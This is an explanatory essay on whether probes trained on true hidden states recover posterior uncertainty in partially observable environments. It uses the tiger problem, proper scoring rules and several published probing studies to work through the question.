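# Do probes trained on true hidden states recover posterior uncertainty?

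## Hidden states, beliefs and probes

In a partially observable environment, the agent cannot see the true state. It receives observations that depend on that state, usually with some noise, and has to choose its actions based on them. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes moves too far or not at all, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors, so it can never be quite sure which intersection it is at.

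The researcher can often read the true state when the agent cannot, because in a simulator it is a variable in the program. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that use this access, which the agent loses when training ends.

The same access allows a simple experiment on a trained agent. The researcher records the vector of numbers in which the agent stores information about its past, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the true state from that vector. The probe outputs probabilities, which could be read as the uncertainty an ideal observer would have in the agent's place. However, each training example labels the vector only with the true state, not with probabilities over the possible states. Whether a probe trained this way recovers the right uncertainty depends largely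 on which uncertainty one means.

### The history and the exact posterior

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has sets of hidden states, actions and observations. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, and an observation rule O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. A POMDP also has a reward, which matters for choosing actions but not for inferring the hidden state. The history is the list of observations and actions so far.

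An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out. It does better if it uses its history, but the history gets longer at every step, so the agent needs a summary of it. The most probable state is a poor summary. A lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, but it can't tell from a single best guess at its position that it is lost.

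An agent can summarize its history with the exact posterior b, which is the probability of each hidden state given the whole history, p(s | history). Much of the literature calls b the belief or belief state. It is a sufficient statistic, which means that once an agent has b, nothing else in the history adds information about the current state.

Updating b does not require going back over the history. The Bayes filter does it in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, call prediction and correction. Prediction carries the old probabilities through the action:

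b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Correction multiplies each result by the chance of the new observation in that state, then rescales so that the total is 1:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) b̄(x), where x runs over all states

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal but cannot tell the other three cells apart. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and moves east. The predicted probabilities for cells 1 to 4 are then 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The agent does not see the goal, so it cannot be in cell 3, and rescaling the other probabilities gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. After a second move east, again without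 seeing the goal, these become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now probably in cell 4, at the east end, even though no single observation distinguishes that cell from cells 1 and 2.

The posterior is easy to compute incorrectly. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left out the prediction step, so it computed the wrong posterior whenever the state could change.

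### The tiger problem

The running example is a smaller problem from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward, with equal odds. The agent can open a door or listen. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger goes behind a random door again. This version of the problem is nearly thirty years old and still in use. Chattopadhayay and Halder test language-model agents on it.

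The posterior is easiest to follow as odds, the probability of "left" divided by the probability of "right". These start at 1. A growl from the left multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a growl from the right divides them by the same number. So the order of the growls makes no difference, and one growl from each side cancels out. All that matters is the net count m, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls since the last reset. On a logarithmic scale each growl adds or subtracts ln 5.67 = 1.735, so the log-odds of "left" are 1.735 m, and

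p(left | history) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.735 m))

| Net count m | Log-odds of "left" | Exact posterior of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.735 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.735 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3.469 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 5.204 | 0.995 |

The sum is exact here because listening leaves the tiger where it is, but most environments are not this simple. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, write the Bayes filter in logarithms and find that the evidence can simply be summed only in special cases, such as when the action leaves the state unchanged or only permutes the states. Otherwise, the prediction step mixes the probabilities of several states before the logarithm is taken, so a running sum no longer gives the posterior.

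The best long-run policy also depends only on this count. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, starting from even odds, the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other (the row at 0.970). If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. Each growl then shifts the log-odds by only 0.62, and a lead of five brings the posterior to about 0.957.

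### What a probe is

Agents built from neural networks do not usually run a Bayes filter. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers and computes a new one at each step from the old one and the latest input. There is an awkward clash of names here, because the literature commonly calls this vector the network's "hidden state". Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, use the phrase that way in the title itself, and so do Zhao and colleagues. In what follows, hidden state always means the true state of the environment. The network's vector, or whatever activations do the same job in another kind of network, is the memory, written m. (The leanest memory that loses nothing in the tiger problem is the net count, so the letter can stand for both.)

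Lambrechts and colleagues write the memory as a function of the history, so running the network over the same observations and actions produces the same vector. The memory therefore cannot contain any information about the hidden state that is not in the history, and it may well contain less.

To fit a probe, the researcher runs the agent, stores its memory at many moments, and pairs each stored vector with a target. The probe is often just a linear map with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, with no gradient flowing into the agent, so the agent behaves as it would have without the probe. Cai and colleagues describe a different practice in earlier work, where true states supervise a belief-learning component and thereby influence the agent, which acts on that component's output.

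A label-trained probe is trained to predict the true hidden state of each sample, "left" or "right", while a posterior-trained probe is trained to predict the exact posterior, such as 0.85 or 0.970. The researcher must first compute that posterior, which requires T, O and a state space small enough for the sums. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the exact filter is often unknown or intractable. Label-trained probes are appealing in large part because most simulators provide the true state without extra computation.

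In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) fitted both kinds of probe to the same networks. They trained small recurrent networks to predict future reward in a task modelled on experiments with mice. A reward comes 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odor, but in one version of the task 10% of the trials have no reward, so the odor doesn't determine whether a reward will come. The researchers described the task with 25 hidden states and computed the exact posterior over them.

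Hennig and colleagues' posterior-trained probe was a linear regression from the memory to that posterior. On held-out data from the version with missing rewards, it explained 67% of the posterior's variance, compared with 41% for the same regression fitted to untrained networks. So a fair share of a probe's success can come from fitting a good readout to a random network. The label-trained probe was a logistic regression that predicted the true state, and they scored it by the log-likelihood it gave to the true states on held-out data. It scored close to the exact posterior, which sets the ceiling on this measure, even though its training data contained no posteriors.

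### Where 0.85 comes from

That result can look odd. In the tiger problem, a label-trained probe receives the memory m = 1 with the label "left" or "right", so the number 0.85 never appears in its data.

The 85% comes from how often each label appears when m = 1. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 games and listens once in each. The tiger is on the left in 500 games, and the growl comes from the left in 425 of those. The tiger is on the right in the other 500, and the growl mistakenly comes from the left in 75 of those. This gives 500 moments with m = 1, and 425 of them, or 85%, have the label "left".

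Longer games give the same figure. After three listens, a net count of 1 means two left growls and one right growl in some order. In 1,000 games, this happens about 163 times with the tiger on the left and 29 times with it on the right, so the tiger is on the left in 85% of these cases. Across all moments with m = 1, in short and long games, the share of "left" labels is still 85%. The probe gets the same input at each of these moments, so it must give the same output. Suppose the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. The best single output is then 0.85.

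Each label is certain, so the uncertainty is all in the proportions of labels. A particle filter represents uncertainty in the same way, approximating the posterior with a population of sampled states. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) illustrates this with the tiger problem, where half the samples start as "left" and half as "right". A growl from the left gives the "left" samples a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.15. The new population represents a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, although every sample is either "left" or "right". Kaelbling and colleagues make a similar point about the exact posterior, b. If the model of the environment is correct, b gives the true probability of being in each state, so it must match the frequencies.

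### Three distributions

The probe's input is the memory, not the full history, so it can learn only the frequency of each label among moments with the same memory. That frequency is the memory posterior, p(s | m). It equals the exact posterior when the memory is the net count, because every history with the same count has the same b, but the two posteriors differ when the memory is poorer.

In this example, an agent always listens three times and remembers only the last growl, which came from the left. In about 62% of such cases, the first two growls also came from the left, and the exact posterior of "left" is 0.995. In 25.5%, the first two disagreed, and the exact posterior is 0.85. In the remaining 13% or so, both came from the right, so the net count is −1 and the exact posterior is 0.15. The memory posterior is 0.85 in all three cases, which is the average of the exact posteriors weighted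 by how often each case occurs. A perfect label-trained probe would therefore output 0.85 every time. This output is calibrated, because the tiger is on the left in 85% of these cases, but it is far from the exact posterior of 0.15 for the history right, right, left.

Researchers sometimes choose a short memory on purpose. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines an approximate belief state that starts from an assumed distribution over the state L steps ago and updates on only the last L observations and actions, while the true belief state uses the full history. The need for a starting distribution shows that a memory posterior depends not only on the memory's contents but also on which histories lead to each memory value, and therefore on how the agent behaves and which moments the researcher records.

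The decoded distribution, q(s | m), is the output of a particular fitted probe. It may differ from the memory posterior, p(s | m), because a probe has a limited form and is trained on a limited number of samples. The average divergence of q(s | m) from p(s | m) is the probe's misfit. The gap between the exact posterior and the memory posterior is information loss, I(S; history | m), which is the information about the hidden state that is in the history but no longer in the memory.

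Papers often also call the decoded distribution a "belief", which can mislead. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted label-trained probes to the activations of a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They call the combined output the agent's estimated belief, but add that probes show that information can be decoded, without giving direct access to what the model believes. The prompt shows the whole grid at every step, so the exact posterior puts all its weight on one state and has an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of zero. The decoded distribution had a mean entropy of 1.49 before the model reasoned about its move and 2.09 after.

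None of that spread can come from the exact posterior. Either the activations no longer encoded the position accurately or the probes decoded them badly, and an average entropy can't distinguish the two. But the entropies were higher, at 2.79 and 3.02, for states left out of the probes' training. The researchers split the states only for the probes, so the split shouldn't have affected the model's activations, and at least part of the uncertainty probably comes from the probes.

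## The view that true labels are enough

The case for label-trained probes rests on a short proof. If the training loss is a strictly proper scoring rule and a few ideal conditions hold, the best possible probe outputs the memory posterior p(s | m) exactly, even though each training target is a single true state. On this view, researchers can train the probe on true states without using the Bayes filter.

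### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a number to a probability forecast after the outcome has occurred. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this number as a reward. A forecaster announces a distribution q, the outcome turns out to be s, and she receives S(q, s). If the outcome really follows the distribution p, her expected reward is

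S(q, p) = Σₛ p(s) S(q, s)

The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every q, so no announcement scores higher on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p, so every other announcement scores lower on average.

Networks train by minimizing a loss, so it is easier to change the sign and treat the score as a penalty. Most recent work does this, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), although Gneiting and Raftery maximize the score.

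Some losses that look sensible are not strictly proper. In the tiger problem with m = 1, the true probability of "left" is 0.85, and the table gives the average penalty for several outputs under four losses. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true state. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the output and the label, where the label is 1 for the true state and 0 for the other. The linear loss is 1 minus the probability the probe gave to the true state. The zero-one loss is 0 if the probe's most probable state was right, 1 if it was wrong, and 0.5 if the two states tied.

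| Output for "left" | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Linear loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.484 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.150 |
| 0.85 | 0.423 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.493 | 0.275 | 0.185 | 0.150 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are lowest when the probe outputs 0.85. The linear loss keeps falling until the output reaches 1, so a probe trained on it would learn to output 1. Gneiting and Raftery give the linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper rule. The zero-one loss is the same for every output above 0.5, which makes it proper but not strictly proper. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a probe that outputs 0.85 from one that outputs 0.99.

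### The proof for cross-entropy

Take all the moments at which the memory has one particular value m. Among them, state s occurs with frequency p(s | m), and the probe gives the same output q(s | m) every time. Its average loss over these moments is

−Σₛ p(s | m) ln q(s | m) = −Σₛ p(s | m) ln p(s | m) + Σₛ p(s | m) ln [p(s | m) / q(s | m)]

The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting Σ p ln p. The first sum is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the probe. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q.

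The KL divergence can't be negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p and summing over the states that can occur gives

Σ p ln (p/q) = −Σ p ln (q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = 1 − Σ q ≥ 0

and the divergence is zero only if q equals p for every state. Averaging over all values of the memory then gives

expected cross-entropy = H(S | m) + average KL divergence of q(s | m) from p(s | m)

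Here H(S | m) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the state that remains once the memory is known. The average divergence is the misfit. The probe can change only the misfit, so the loss is lowest when the misfit is zero, which happens when the probe outputs p(s | m) for every memory value that occurs. At m = 1 in the tiger problem, the entropy is 0.423, and an output of 0.95 adds a divergence of 0.070.

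Because the memory is a function of the history, the conditional entropy H(S | m) equals H(S | history) plus the information loss, I(S; history | m). For example, suppose an agent listens three times but remembers only the last growl. An ideal observer with all three growls would have an average loss of 0.183. Forgetting the first two adds 0.240, for a total of 0.423. No amount of training can bring the average loss of a probe on this agent's memory below 0.423, because the memory contains only the last growl.

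The proof applies to the memory posterior, p(s | m), and extends to the exact posterior only when the information loss is zero. A defender of label-trained probes can regard this as an advantage, because p(s | m) is the right answer if the question is how much uncertainty remains given the agent's memory, even when the agent has forgotten something.

### The proof for squared error

Squared error is the usual loss for predicting quantities, and it might seem a poor way to get a whole distribution. Let y be the target, f(m) the probe's output, and μ(m) = E[y | m] the average target among moments with memory m. Then

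E‖y − f(m)‖² = E‖y − μ(m)‖² + E‖μ(m) − f(m)‖²

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2 E[(y − μ(m)) · (μ(m) − f(m))], which is zero because, for a fixed m, μ(m) − f(m) is constant and y − μ(m) averages to zero. The spread of the targets around their own mean doesn't depend on the probe, so the loss is lowest when f(m) equals the conditional mean, μ(m).

What this mean contains depends on how the researcher codes the state. Suppose the target is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the true state and 0 everywhere else. The average of its entry for state s is then

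1 × p(s | m) + 0 × (1 − p(s | m)) = p(s | m)

At m = 1 in the tiger problem, 85% of the targets are (1, 0) and 15% are (0, 1), and their mean is (0.85, 0.15). The mean of the labels is the entire posterior. Squared error on one-hot labels is the Brier score, so for a discrete state coded this way it loses nothing compared with cross-entropy. (If the target is a single number such as a position, the mean is only an average position and does not determine the distribution.)

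The result doesn't depend on a softmax either. One-hot targets always sum to 1, so their means do too, and an unrestricted probe would still learn valid probabilities with no constraint on its outputs.

### One theorem behind both proofs

Cross-entropy and the Brier score both come from a construction that statisticians worked out for human forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery credit it to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971). It begins with a strictly convex function G, defined on all the probability distributions over the states. For each forecast q, take the plane that touches the graph of G at q, and let the reward S(q, s) be the height of that plane at the distribution that gives state s probability 1:

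S(q, s) = G(q) + G′(q) · (eₛ − q)

where eₛ is the one-hot vector for s and G′(q) is the slope of G at q. If the states really follow p, averaging the rewards gives the height of the same plane at p. The graph of a strictly convex function lies above its tangent planes everywhere except at the point of contact. The expected reward is therefore below G(p) unless q = p, so the rule is strictly proper.

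Choosing G(p) = Σ p ln p gives S(q, s) = ln q(s), which is the negative of cross-entropy, and choosing G(p) = Σ p² − 1 gives the negative of the Brier score. Apart from some technical conditions, the converse of the theorem also holds, so every strictly proper rule for a finite set of outcomes comes from a strictly convex G.

The gap between the best expected reward and the actual one, S(p, p) − S(q, p), is a Bregman divergence when G is smooth. It is the KL divergence for cross-entropy and the squared distance between p and q for the Brier score. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (Banerjee, Guo and Wang, 2005) proves that the conditional mean is the unique best predictor for every Bregman loss and that, under mild conditions, no other losses have the mean as their best predictor. With one-hot labels, the conditional mean is the memory posterior, so the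 proof for squared error extends to every Bregman loss.

### From forecasters to neural networks

The early literature on proper scoring rules was about people. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, researchers in the 1970s used these rules to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Savage described his representation of these rules as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007.

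The same mathematics applies when an optimizer, rather than a self-interested forecaster, maximizes the score. Gneiting and Raftery describe how to estimate a model's parameters by maximizing its average score on a sample. By the usual large-sample arguments, the estimate approaches the true parameters as the sample grows.

Neural network researchers derived the result for classifiers several times. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, cite a 1973 proof for two classes and squared error, and new derivations from 1989 to 1991. They added their own short proofs because they thought the point was still poorly understood. People often expected a classifier's outputs to be close to 0 or 1, and took anything in between as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an intermediate output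 may mean that the classes overlap. The 0.85 in the tiger problem is such an output, and further training should not change it.

They also ran simulations in which each input was a single number drawn from distributions they had chosen, so they could compute the true posterior at every point. One problem had three classes with bell curves of equal width and different centers. The other had two classes, each a mixture of two bell curves, arranged so that the more probable class changed several times across the range. Three kinds of network, trained on 4,000 samples per class with only one-hot labels, gave outputs close to the true posterior wherever samples were common.

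The agreement was weaker where samples were rare. One kind of network gave outputs near zero there whatever the true posterior was, and another behaved erratically. Networks trained with squared error and with cross-entropy were about equally accurate. The training didn't force the outputs to add up to 1, but they nearly did in the well-sampled regions. These results are good evidence that real networks can do what the theorem describes, at least with one input and thousands of samples, but a probe on an agent's memory may have hundreds of inputs.

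### Why exact posteriors would give the same probe

The view has another argument in its favor, which follows from the proof for squared error. Suppose the researcher did compute the exact posterior b for every history and trained the probe on that instead. The best output would be the average of b among the histories that lead to the same memory. For the agent that remembers only the last growl, this is again 0.85. In general,

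E[b(s) | m] = Σₕ p(h | m) p(s | h) = p(s | m)

where h runs over the histories with memory m. A posterior-trained probe and a label-trained probe therefore have the same optimum, and the same holds if both use cross-entropy.

Exact posteriors are still smoother targets. For an agent that stores the net count, a probe trained on posteriors gets the target 0.85 every time m = 1, while a probe trained on labels gets ones and zeros and has to average many of them to estimate 0.85. Training on exact posteriors may therefore take fewer samples, but with unlimited data that advantage disappears, and running the Bayes filter would bring no benefit.

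### The conditions

These results depend on unlimited data. The proofs use averages over the true joint distribution of memories and states, but a real probe minimizes an average over a sample, and with few samples it can easily become overconfident. This difficulty is hard to see in the tiger problem, because the value m = 1 recurs often and the researcher can count its labels. But when a memory consists of several hundred real numbers, almost every stored vector is unique and has exactly one label.

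The proofs also require an unrestricted probe, because the best output is chosen separately for each value of m. In a particular case, it may be enough for the probe to be able to represent p(s | m). In the tiger problem, the log-odds of "left" are 1.735 m, so a logistic regression with a weight of 1.735 and no offset gives the exact answer. But a researcher who doesn't know p(s | m) usually can't tell in advance whether a linear probe can represent it.

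Training must reach the global minimum of the loss. This is not much of a problem for a linear probe with a softmax, since its cross-entropy has no suboptimal local minima. A probe with hidden layers has no such guarantee. Richard and Lippmann found that their networks' accuracy was fairly sensitive to the step size, which they had to choose carefully for each loss.

The training samples must come from the population the researcher wants to describe. In the 1,000 one-listen tiger games, a growl from the left came with the label "left" 425 times and "right" 75 times. If a researcher counts each misleading growl twice to give the probe more practice on hard cases, the numbers become 425 and 150, and the best output for "left" drops from 0.85 to 0.74. Richard and Lippmann warn against selecting frequently confused examples.

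They also give a correction for cases where the states have different overall frequencies in training and in use. It divides each output by its state's training frequency, multiplies by the frequency in use, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the tiger is on the left in half of the training games but 80% of the new ones, an output of 0.85 for "left" becomes 0.96. The correction works only if each state still produces the same memories as often as it did in training. A change in the agent's policy will usually break this condition, because the agent then takes different paths through the environment and stores different memories.

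### Reading position from a predictive network

In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) relied on the argument to ask whether a recurrent network's memory contains a belief. An agent moved at random, and a network received the agent's observations and actions and learned to predict what it would see. One version predicted the next image. Others used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network learns to tell a real future observation from one drawn at random. A variant called CPC|Action also received the actions that led up to that future observation. This training used neither rewards nor the true state.

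The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's true position and orientation from the memory, with no gradient flowing back. Their simplest environment was a square room on a grid, where the agent could see only the five-by-five square of cells around itself. In one episode with a CPC|Action network that predicted 30 steps ahead, the agent at first saw nothing informative. The decoded distribution was wide and shrank only as the agent's moves ruled out some positions. At step 32 the agent saw the top wall, and the distribution immediately narrowed to three neighboring states. It settled on one after about 20 more steps.

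Guo and colleagues concluded that the memory encodes the agent's uncertainty as well as its position. The episode looks a lot like Bayesian filtering, including the slow elimination of positions through movement alone. But they did not calculate the exact posterior for comparison, although the Bayes filter for a room like this should take little compute. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether three states were the right number at step 32. An overconfident probe would also have narrowed its output when the agent saw the wall.

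They ran most of their experiments in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. They used four levels: a room with objects in fixed places, a room with objects in random places, a maze, and a hilly terrain. The probe was a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a softmax over discretized positions and four orientations. They measured its classification loss on held-out episodes. The table gives the position and orientation losses for three of the methods.

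| Level | Next-image prediction | CPC\|Action, 1 step ahead | CPC\|Action, 30 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objects | 0.118 | 0.689 | 0.240 |
| Random objects | 0.517 | 2.274 | 0.689 |
| Maze | 0.178 | 0.638 | 0.182 |
| Terrain | 1.831 | 3.348 | 1.589 |

These losses are useful for comparing memories. Every column used the same kind of probe and labels, so the large gap between predicting 1 step and 30 steps ahead probably reflects what the memory contained. The losses are less useful for measuring uncertainty, because each one is the sum of the conditional entropy and the probe's misfit. If the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.689 is almost exactly what a perfect probe would get from a memory that always left two equally likely poses (ln 2 is 0.693), but a mediocre probe could get the same loss from a memory that determined the pose completely.

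The room with random objects shows how the decoded distribution can differ from an ideal observer's. The room is almost symmetric, and only faint pulses of light moving along the walls distinguish one side from the other. The decoded distribution often had mirrored copies of the agent's position, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the symmetry. But the pulses were part of the observations, so an ideal observer could have used them to tell the sides apart, and some of this ambiguity is probably information loss.

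The probes in these four levels also received the agent's initial position and orientation. Their output therefore estimates p(s | m, starting pose), and some of the information in it may come from the starting pose rather than from m.

### Hallways and forgotten objects

Guo and colleagues found little uncertainty about position in the ordinary levels, because the agent can see far into the distance. To create uncertainty, they built another level with two parallel hallways. The agent starts in one at random and can't tell which until it is near the exit. This time the probe did not receive the starting pose. The decoded distribution was split between the hallways until the agent could peek out, then settled on the correct one. This happened with all three main methods.

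This is the closest the study comes to a check against an exact posterior, because here the posterior can be worked out by hand. If the hallways look the same and the agent is equally likely to start in either, each has a posterior probability of one half until the exit comes into view. The study shows the split in pictures but doesn't report the probabilities, so readers can check only its general shape.

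The loss of information is clearer with the objects. The researchers built two versions of a small room with two randomly placed objects. Touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point in one version and did nothing in the other. When the objects did nothing, the decoded distribution showed their positions only while they were in view. When touching them sent the agent back, the distribution still showed their positions after the agent turned away, and the CPC|Action loss for object position fell from 0.164 to 0.086. The distribution could also rule out places where the agent had looked and found nothing.

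An ideal observer would have remembered the objects in both versions, so the exact posterior would have hidden the difference between the two networks. The label-trained probe recovered something closer to the memory posterior, as the proof predicts.

In the level with fixed objects, by contrast, the probes predicted object positions very well, with losses between 0.040 and 0.049, but Guo and colleagues think the probes had memorized where the objects always are. This is consistent with the theorem. If an object is always in the same place, p(s | m) gives that place probability 1 for every m, even if the memory is empty. The memory posterior includes whatever is constant in the training population, so a confident decoded distribution need not mean that the agent's memory holds the information.

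### Generating whole states from an agent's memory

A classifier over positions works when the list of possible states is short. In *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, also from 2018, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues wanted a distribution over the full state of a game. In their version of Pac-Man, the agent sees only a 5-by-5 window of a 15-by-19 maze, while the hidden state includes every ghost and piece of food. They trained a generative model called DRAW to produce complete states given an agent's memory. Each sample is a whole maze, so the model can represent uncertainty about several things at once.

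Moreno and colleagues fitted a new DRAW model to each of three agents. The model-free agent had learned from reward alone, the unsupervised agent had also learned to reconstruct its observations, and the supervised agent had also learned to predict the true state. Because the true states had already shaped the supervised agent's memory, it is not a pure case of probing. The decoded predictions were best for the supervised agent and worst for the model-free one. Samples for the supervised agent tracked the ghosts and the food the agent had already eaten. The researchers concluded that model-free agents often capture "rather limited notions of uncertainty about the world".

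They did not compare any of these distributions with an exact posterior either. They evaluated the distributions by looking at samples and maps of the entropy in each cell, and by a loss called the negative ELBO, an upper bound on cross-entropy used for models whose exact probabilities are hard to compute. This loss includes the conditional entropy, the misfit and the slack in the bound, so a higher value for the model-free agent could come from any of them. The comparison may also favor the supervised agent. Its original training used a DRAW model too, so its memory may be unusually easy for another DRAW model to read.

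The comparison between the model-free and unsupervised agents avoids that problem, and it suggests that the model-free memory held less information. It is harder to tell whether that memory's uncertainty was wrong, because a wide distribution over the position of a ghost that has been out of sight for some time may be exactly right. But the agent's history determines which pieces of food it has eaten, so an ideal observer would have no doubt about them, and any doubt in the decoded distribution must come from the memory or from the model that decodes it.

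Hennig and colleagues made the comparison that these two studies lack. They scored a label-trained probe and the exact posterior, and found the two close. Researchers have since applied label-trained probes to language models, including gpt-oss-20b in a 2026 study by Okcu and colleagues. That study found higher entropies for states left out of the probes' training, which is consistent with the proof because it gives no guarantee outside the training population.

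## The view that exact posteriors are needed

The proof in favor of true labels shows only that a probe trained on them converges to the memory posterior, p(s | m). But researchers often want to know whether an agent is as uncertain as it should be, given everything it has seen. That requires comparison with the exact posterior b, and a label-trained probe can converge perfectly and still be far from b. On this view, researchers have to run the Bayes filter, even if that limits them to environments small enough for the calculation.

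People who hold this view can accept the theorem about scoring rules, because their objection follows from the same cross-entropy if we group the training examples by history instead of by memory.

### Three terms in the loss

Take all the moments at which the agent has had one particular history. Among them, s is the true state with frequency b(s). The memory is a function of the history, so it has the same value at all of these moments, and the probe gives the same output. By the same step as before, its average loss over them, −Σₛ b(s) ln q(s | m), equals the entropy of b plus the KL divergence of the decoded distribution from b. Averaging over histories gives

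expected cross-entropy = H(S | history) + average KL divergence of q(s | m) from b

Grouping by memory gave H(S | m) plus the misfit for the same loss, and H(S | m) is H(S | history) plus the information loss. Therefore

expected cross-entropy = H(S | history) + I(S; history | m) + misfit

Both formulas for the loss contain H(S | history), and removing it from each leaves

average KL divergence of q(s | m) from b = I(S; history | m) + misfit

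More data or a more flexible probe may reduce the misfit, but changing the probe will not affect the information loss. The remaining term, H(S | history), is the loss of an ideal observer, and it depends on the environment and on how the agent explores it.

### One forgotten growl

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem always listens twice but remembers only the second growl. The two growls come from the same side in 74.5% of games, and the exact posterior for that side is then 0.970. In the other 25.5% they disagree, and the exact posterior is 0.5. The average entropy of these posteriors is 0.278 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the lowest loss any observer can reach.

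The memory holds less information, so the best probe outputs 0.85 for the side of the second growl and has a loss of 0.423 nats. The table shows the source of the 0.145-nat difference when the second growl came from the left.

| First growl | Share of cases | Exact posterior of "left" | Probe's output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 74.5% | 0.970 | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Right | 25.5% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.337 |

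The probe is calibrated, but in a quarter of these cases the growls have cancelled out and it still gives 85%.

The difference affects what the agent should do. With an exact posterior of 0.970, opening the door away from the growls earns 6.7 points on average, but at 0.85 it loses 6.5. An agent that knows only the last growl can therefore never expect to gain by opening a door, although its full history often makes opening one worthwhile.

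A researcher who sees only the label loss can't detect any of this. At least three quite different situations give a loss of 0.423:

| Situation | H(S \| history) | Information loss | Misfit | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listen, remembered, perfect probe | 0.423 | 0 | 0 | 0.423 |
| Two listens, only the last remembered, perfect probe | 0.278 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.423 |
| Two listens, net count remembered, timid probe | 0.278 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.423 |

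The timid probe correctly outputs 0.5 when the growls disagree, but only 0.742 when they agree. Computing the exact posterior distinguishes the one-listen game, where the probe matches an ideal observer, from the other two, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other, because the average divergence from b is 0.145 in both.

### Target or yardstick

Training a probe on exact posteriors instead of true hidden states doesn't change its best possible output, because the average of the posterior b given the memory m is p(s | m). If the memory has lost information about the first growl, training on exact posteriors can't restore it.

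The equivalence goes further than the best output. For any one history, the average label loss is −Σ b(s) ln q(s | m), as in the derivation above, and this is also the cross-entropy of a probe whose target is b itself. The two expected losses are therefore equal for every setting of the probe's parameters. For squared error they differ by a constant:

E‖eₛ − f(m)‖² = E‖eₛ − b‖² + E‖b − f(m)‖²

The probe can't influence the constant E‖eₛ − b‖², which is the scatter of the one-hot labels around the exact posterior. So even a restricted probe, such as a linear one that can't represent p(s | m), would have the same best fit whether it is trained on one-hot labels or exact posteriors.

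This requires both probes to use the same loss and the same population. Hennig and colleagues used logistic regression for the labels and linear regression for the posteriors, so their two probes could have differed even with unlimited data. It also requires the researcher's model of the environment to be correct. If the filter has a mistake, like the missing prediction step in the early version of *Belief-State Engine*, a probe trained on its posteriors will learn the mistake. The true states in a simulator are correct even if the researcher is wrong about T and O.

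With unlimited data, exact posteriors are unnecessary as a training target, though they are less noisy than true-state labels when data are limited. They are still needed to measure I(S; history | m), the information about the state that is in the history but missing from the memory, because a data set of memories and true states doesn't contain the history.

### Networks and Bayes-optimal agents

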